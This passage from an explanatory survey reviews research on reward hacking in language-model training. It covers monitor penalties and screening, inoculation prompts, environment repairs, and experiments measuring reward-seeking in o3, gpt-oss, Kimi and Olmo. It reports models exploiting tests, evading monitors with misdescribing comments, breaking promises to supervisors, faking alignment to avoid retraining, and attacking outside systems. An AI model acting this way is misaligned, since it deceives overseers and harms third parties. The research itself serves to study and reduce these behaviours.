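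Across all the monitors, accuracy correlated with programming performance, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At the same monitor accuracy, programming performance was 2.3% higher with screening than with penalties. Penalties protected better against hacking but did more harm when the monitor flagged honest work, so the choice between the two methods depends partly on the monitor.

The evidence that penalties protect better than screening is inconclusive. Hacking exceeded 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40% to 60%, so an average over three runs can be misleading. When the researchers randomly changed some of the exact labels to reduce accuracy to 90%, the penalty runs averaged 15% hacking, mostly because of one run.

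That run also shows how a penalty can be too small. If an exploit earns 1 and the monitor catches 90% of exploits, a penalty of 1 leaves an average reward of 0.1. On a hard problem where nearly every honest attempt earns 0, training still favours the exploit. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. By the same reasoning, a monitor with 70% accuracy should have done even worse, yet none of its three penalty runs exceeded 20% hacking. Whether a model finds an exploit early enough for training to reinforce it seems to depend partly on luck.

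Screening has a different weakness. In one run with the probe, the monitor eventually discarded more than half of the attempts. The few hacks it missed then made up most of each update, and hacking spread quickly.

Once a monitor's verdicts affect the reward, the monitor becomes another proxy that the model can learn to exploit. In the runs where the model learned to hack, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, while it changed little in the others. In one of these runs, the model wrote much longer answers, which were harder for the monitor to assess. In another, it added more comments that misdescribed the code. These runs were too few to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitor. A developer can check for evasion by auditing some attempts that the monitor did not flag.

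### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the exploit, then removes it when people use the model. This does not require a monitor. Developers hope the model will learn to use the exploit only when asked. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an early success in which a model trained on examples of test hacking, with prompts that requested the hacks, did not learn to hack.

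In that experiment the model imitated examples that researchers had prepared, but in reinforcement learning it has to find the exploits itself. The instruction may help it find them. *Steering RL Training* tested several instructions, including one that told the model its only objective was to pass the tests, one that asked it to look for weaknesses in the environment, and one that explained the loophole.

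The results varied widely between runs. After the researchers removed the instruction, some models rarely hacked, while others did so almost as often as if there had been no intervention. The most protective prompt combined the instruction to pass the tests with an explanation of the loophole, but it also reduced programming performance the most. Developers can only explain a loophole they already know about, and they could usually fix it instead. A general instruction is more useful against unknown exploits, but it did not protect reliably in this benchmark. Inoculation may also limit wider misbehaviour, which the benchmark did not measure.

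### Repairing the environments

The most direct remedy is to fix the tasks and rewards that allow the exploit. In August 2026, Anthropic described how it had done this for its own models. A developer can also roll back training by returning to a saved version from before the model learned the unwanted behaviour, as Anthropic did in February when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview training.

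The PRIME experiments suggest why a rollback may be better than continuing with a repaired reward. Better tests quickly reduced the hacking, but the model resumed it about seven times as fast when the faulty tests returned. A rollback restores an earlier version of the policy that has not yet learned the exploit. However, the developer has to notice the problem and identify when it began, and the model also loses everything useful it learned after that point.

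By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Its automated review had found more reward hacks and configuration errors than its staff could fix. The company also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It introduced a common specification for rewards and environments, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, a figure that includes broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking. Repaired environments had to be certified again before returning to training.

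The new process still missed some faults. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic has since been tightening its rules for dismissing a warning. These mistaken dismissals are a reason to audit reviewers' decisions as well as the model's work, especially when reviewers are under pressure to keep a run going.

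After the incidents in which its models entered outside systems, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It added a classifier that detects attempts to escape or probe an environment, and modified it for use in training so that models would have no incentive to evade it. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed manual review or a newer classifier.

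Anthropic believes that these repairs are a major reason its released models are less likely to seek reward in the more dangerous ways. That is plausible, but it has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical production model trained without the repairs. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that has no permitted solution. It also reported that reward hacking becomes harder to monitor and reduce as models advance.

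## What a model learns from a flawed reward

Repairing a reward stops it from reinforcing an exploit, but the model keeps what it has already learned. The coding model in the PRIME experiments, for example, quickly resumed hacking when the incomplete tests returned. A developer therefore needs to know how such a model will behave with new tasks and graders.

A model trained on a flawed reward can learn a narrow trick, a general habit of exploiting checks, or reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader will reward, even when this goes against what users or developers want.

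### Tricks, habits and reward-seeking

One model in Egashira and colleagues' experiments learned to begin its answers with "Certainly" because a faulty verifier accepted any answer containing that word. This trick is narrow because it earns no reward from any other verifier. A model with a general habit of exploiting flawed checks looks for gaps in any check it is given, including kinds of gap it never exploited in training.

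The natural way to tell the two apart is to test the model on new exploits. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned four models, ranging from 4 to 120 billion parameters, on one set of exploits and measured how much the behaviour carried over to held-out exploits. They chose this design because none of the reinforcement learning runs they could feasibly study had produced much hacking. Many of the apparent hacks in those runs were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests failed to catch.

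Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because it concerns the model's reasons. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of it with and without reward hacking. The agent in the boat race hacked its reward but was not a reward-seeker, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model is a reward-seeker that doesn't hack if it could hardcode the test results but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. If it expects the grader to miss the trick and hardcodes the results, it does both. A model that solves the task without considering the grader does neither.

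In their pure forms, the three outcomes lead to different behaviour when circumstances change:

| What the model learned | The developer closes the exploit | A new kind of exploit appears | The model comes to believe that the grader penalises exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trick | The trick stops working | Ignores it | Carries on |
| Habit of exploiting checks | Looks for another exploit | Often uses it | Mostly carries on |
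| Reward-seeking | Does what it expects the grader to reward | Uses it if it expects the grader to accept it | Stops |

A real model may combine these, or behave differently in a chat than in a coding task.

### Why a reward-seeker can look well behaved

Suppose a grader detects every attempt to tamper with the tests. A model whose goal is working software leaves the tests alone, and so does a model whose goal is the grader's approval. Their work gets the same scores, so training does not favour either model.

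*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong cue may not work on a reward-seeker. The remedy is to add training tasks in which following the cue does not achieve the goal. For example, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and moving the coin to the left would expose the mistake. But a reward-seeker's cue is the grader's verdict, and the grader also scores the added tasks. The reward-seeker behaves well on those tasks if the verdict is correct, but if it is wrong, training rewards the reward-seeker more than a model that shares the developer's goal.

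The two models behave differently when nobody grades the work, when the grader is faulty, or when the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards change. A good result on an alignment test is therefore weak evidence of alignment, because a reward-seeker that recognises the test will try to pass it. Training against bad behaviour may also teach the model only where graders penalise that behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study as preliminary support for this, in which alignment training generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

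### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

Learning to hack can also affect how a model behaves when there is nothing to exploit, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike the training tasks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same pattern. Misalignment scores rose when a model began to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to, so reinforcement learning on the tasks was not enough to cause the rise. When the researchers used inoculation prompts, which presented hacking as acceptable during training, models that hacked had about the same misalignment scores as models that had never learned to. What a model learns from a hack seems to depend partly on whether it treats the hack as wrongdoing.

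The researchers also tried to teach the model in advance that hacking is compatible with good behaviour, by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents in which another language model presented this as established fact. The model adopted the belief by every measure they used. It stated the belief when asked, defended it in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably. But unlike the inoculation prompts, the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. A model can apparently hold a belief firmly in conversation without the belief changing what it learns from its reward.

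*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study by AISI, reports emergent misalignment in open models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo. Runs that relied on prompts produced the most extreme examples, but some runs that relied on synthetic documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment. Misalignment was more common when the model reasoned about the hack.

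### Looking for reward-seeking directly

The simplest evidence of reward-seeking is a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. In its reasoning, a late checkpoint noted the conflict and disregarded the user's request.

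On tests designed to reveal reasoning about the grader, an early and a late checkpoint mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39–42%. But whether a model writes about its grader doesn't reliably show whether it is acting on a belief about it.

Telling a model in the prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well either, because the model may recognise the test. Given a conflict between its grader and its users, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and followed the users. One model explained that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

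### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs through training and observe whether its behaviour changes. They first used documents that described the preference of only one authority, such as the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. If a model reads that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and starts to use them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and used them.

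The final method tests whether a model follows the grader or users when their preferences conflict. One copy of the model is given documents saying that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy is given documents saying the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents, which include news articles, internal memos and academic papers, describe these preferences but never how AI models respond to them, because the model might simply imitate the response.

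This precaution matters because documents about reward hacking can raise or lower a model's own rate of hacking, depending on how they portray it. Anthropic found this with documents describing models that did or did not hack.

Each authority's preference has about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, so each copy reads about 20 million. If R is the share of a copy's programs with the feature, the result is the difference

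$$\Delta = \text{logit}\, R(\text{grader for, other against}) - \text{logit}\, R(\text{grader against, other for}), \qquad \text{logit}\, R = \ln \frac{R}{1-R}$$

The logit makes results comparable when a feature is already very common or very rare. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 89% to 99% multiplies them by about 12.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified which of the three a version had been trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, swapping the beliefs about the grader and users changed the use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

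On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its intended preference less well than the other versions. Training had still moved it towards users. So a positive result doesn't reliably show whom a model favours overall, and a change between two versions is better evidence.

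### What changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3. They used three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They also reversed each belief, which brought the total to 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. This helps rule out the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, which should have affected every pairing. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and mixed on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

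Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise: grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Broke its promise: grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference in log-odds |
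|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Swapping the beliefs roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. A model loyal to the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against broken promises, reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and used the tool anyway.

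The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Its dishonesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward and nearly disappeared when that belief changed. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, gave a similar result. But both scenarios resemble those in the documents, so they may show the effect at its strongest. The researchers also cannot rule out that some difference between the sets of documents favours one authority.

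They then tested two models that others had trained to hack. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Training on hacks made both models more sensitive to the grader, but the hack-trained Kimi was still less sensitive than the original gpt-oss.

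### No effect in Olmo 3

In December 2026, a course project failed to replicate the o3 result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found that the training had not made Olmo favour its grader.

The test may have been too weak to detect reward-seeking in Olmo. The method works only if a model recalls the documents during a task and connects them with its own situation. Højmark and colleagues found low recall on some tasks even in their own experiments, and Olmo 3 is smaller than gpt-oss-120b. *Shallow Beliefs* also shows that a model can pass every test of belief without the belief having the expected effect. The result from Olmo would be more informative if the same documents revealed reward-seeking in a copy of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader.

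The other possibility is that RLVR does not always produce reward-seeking. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points, which suggests that models differ widely, so a result near zero for Olmo is not unusual.

RLVR did affect how Olmo reasons about tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that 32-billion-parameter versions of the model mentioned being under evaluation about twice as often after roughly three more weeks of RLVR, though a model can notice a test without siding with the grader. The study also found that supervised training on examples had increased these mentions and that DPO, which trains directly on preferences, had then nearly eliminated them. Because DPO came before RLVR, it may have removed habits that reinforcement learning would otherwise have amplified. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate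 how the results of reinforcement learning can depend on the starting point, including a "rich-get-richer" effect in which training amplifies what is already common.

The amount and variety of training may matter too. OpenAI has not published the tasks it trained o3 on, so outsiders cannot compare the two runs directly.

### Which traits training makes more common

A simple formula shows why the starting point matters. Suppose each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its advantage. If a share p of attempts has some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, that share changes at the rate

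$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without the trait. Suppose attempts that reason about the grader pass 70% of the time and others pass 50%. The rate is 0.018 if a tenth of attempts have the trait, but only about 0.0002 if one in a thousand does. If both kinds of attempt pass equally often, the trait does not spread at all.

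The right side of the formula is the covariance between the trait and the reward. In a real model, this can give the wrong direction. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) explains why by dividing the possible changes in a model's output into independent patterns. Let $z_k$ and $r_k$ be the strength of the trait's and the reward's association with pattern k, and let $\mu_k$ be how easily changes to the parameters move that pattern. Then, at the start of idealised policy-gradient training,

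$$\text{covariance} = \sum_k z_k r_k + \text{residual}, \qquad \text{change in the trait} = \sum_k \mu_k z_k r_k$$

The residual is the part of the covariance that small changes to the parameters cannot affect. Suppose the residual is zero and there are two patterns, one that contributes +0.02 to the covariance and has μ = 10, and another that contributes −0.05 and has μ = 1. The covariance is −0.03, so attempts with the trait score worse than average. Yet the trait initially spreads, at a rate of 10 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.15, because the first pattern is easier to change. The paper uses this result to explain why standard training tends to make answers longer. A developer who measured only whether talk about the grader was correlated with high reward could similarly mispredict whether training would make it more common.

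Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that change how common a trait is. If developers knew which pressure was spreading a harmful trait, they could remove the cause. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

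To see the reasoning behind this prediction, suppose a developer has a budget of 10,000 attempts. If they are all in one environment, the model can practise a trick that works only there up to 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 environments, the model can practise each local trick at most 100 times. But the model can try to work out what the grader will check in any environment, so it can still practise this strategy in all 10,000 attempts, provided that what it learns in one environment carries over to the others.

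*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, works through a toy version of this argument. The model makes each attempt either by reasoning about reward or by using a local skill. It can improve at both, and it improves faster at whichever it uses more. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better from the start or if the model learns it fast enough to catch up. Adding environments usually helps reward-seeking as long as it transfers at least as well as the local skills. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

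The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. For instance, the toy model assumes that getting better at a task does not make a reward-seeker any better at it. The author had not tested the predictions on language models and suggested first measuring each quantity in small experiments.

One commenter on the post also argued that reasoning about reward takes extra work, so if it works only by drawing on local skills, training should favour those skills alone. Another objection was that arithmetic also transfers well between environments but isn't reward-seeking. This limits what the prediction implies about safety, because working out what the user wants is also useful almost everywhere, and varied training might favour that instead. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, earns no more than this when graders are accurate, but it earns more when they are often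 wrong.

### Does reward become an aim?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a trained agent does not necessarily try to obtain reward. It can learn to take actions that earn high reward without having any concept of reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats one of Turner's examples, an agent that grabs any trash it sees. Rewarding the agent for cleaning up could strengthen the link between seeing trash and grabbing it, even if the agent never considers how it earns the reward.

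The boat-racing agent fits this account, and Olmo may too. The late o3 checkpoint does not, because its actions changed with its beliefs about the grader. That would not happen if training had only strengthened particular responses to particular situations. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation had been helping it to score well.

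This shows that training can produce a model that represents its grader and acts on that representation. It does not refute Turner, who said only that reward need not become an aim. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could, and thinks its drive to "solve the task" is probably limited to certain kinds of coding. But if the trend from GPT-3 to o3 continues, the commenter expects reinforcement learning to become unsafe for reasons similar to those that would make a pure reward-maximiser unsafe.

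Meinke goes further and says that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Meinke argues that training had surely not rewarded breaking into that company, so the models must have worked out that it would help them score well. But a general habit of getting round obstacles could also explain an attack that training never rewarded. Anthropic investigated similar incidents with its own models and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. One would have to change what the models believed about their grader and see whether they still attacked to decide between these explanations. The results from Olmo and Kimi K2.5 also count against the claim that reward-seeking is nearly universal.

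A model that clearly seeks reward may value approval for its own sake, or it may be trying to avoid retraining so that it can pursue another goal later. Højmark and colleagues' test gives the same result in both cases. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by some of the same researchers, lists as an open question whether reward-seekers are harder to align. The researchers think the argument that they are is strongest for a model with another goal, because it could behave as its overseers wish during training to keep that goal.
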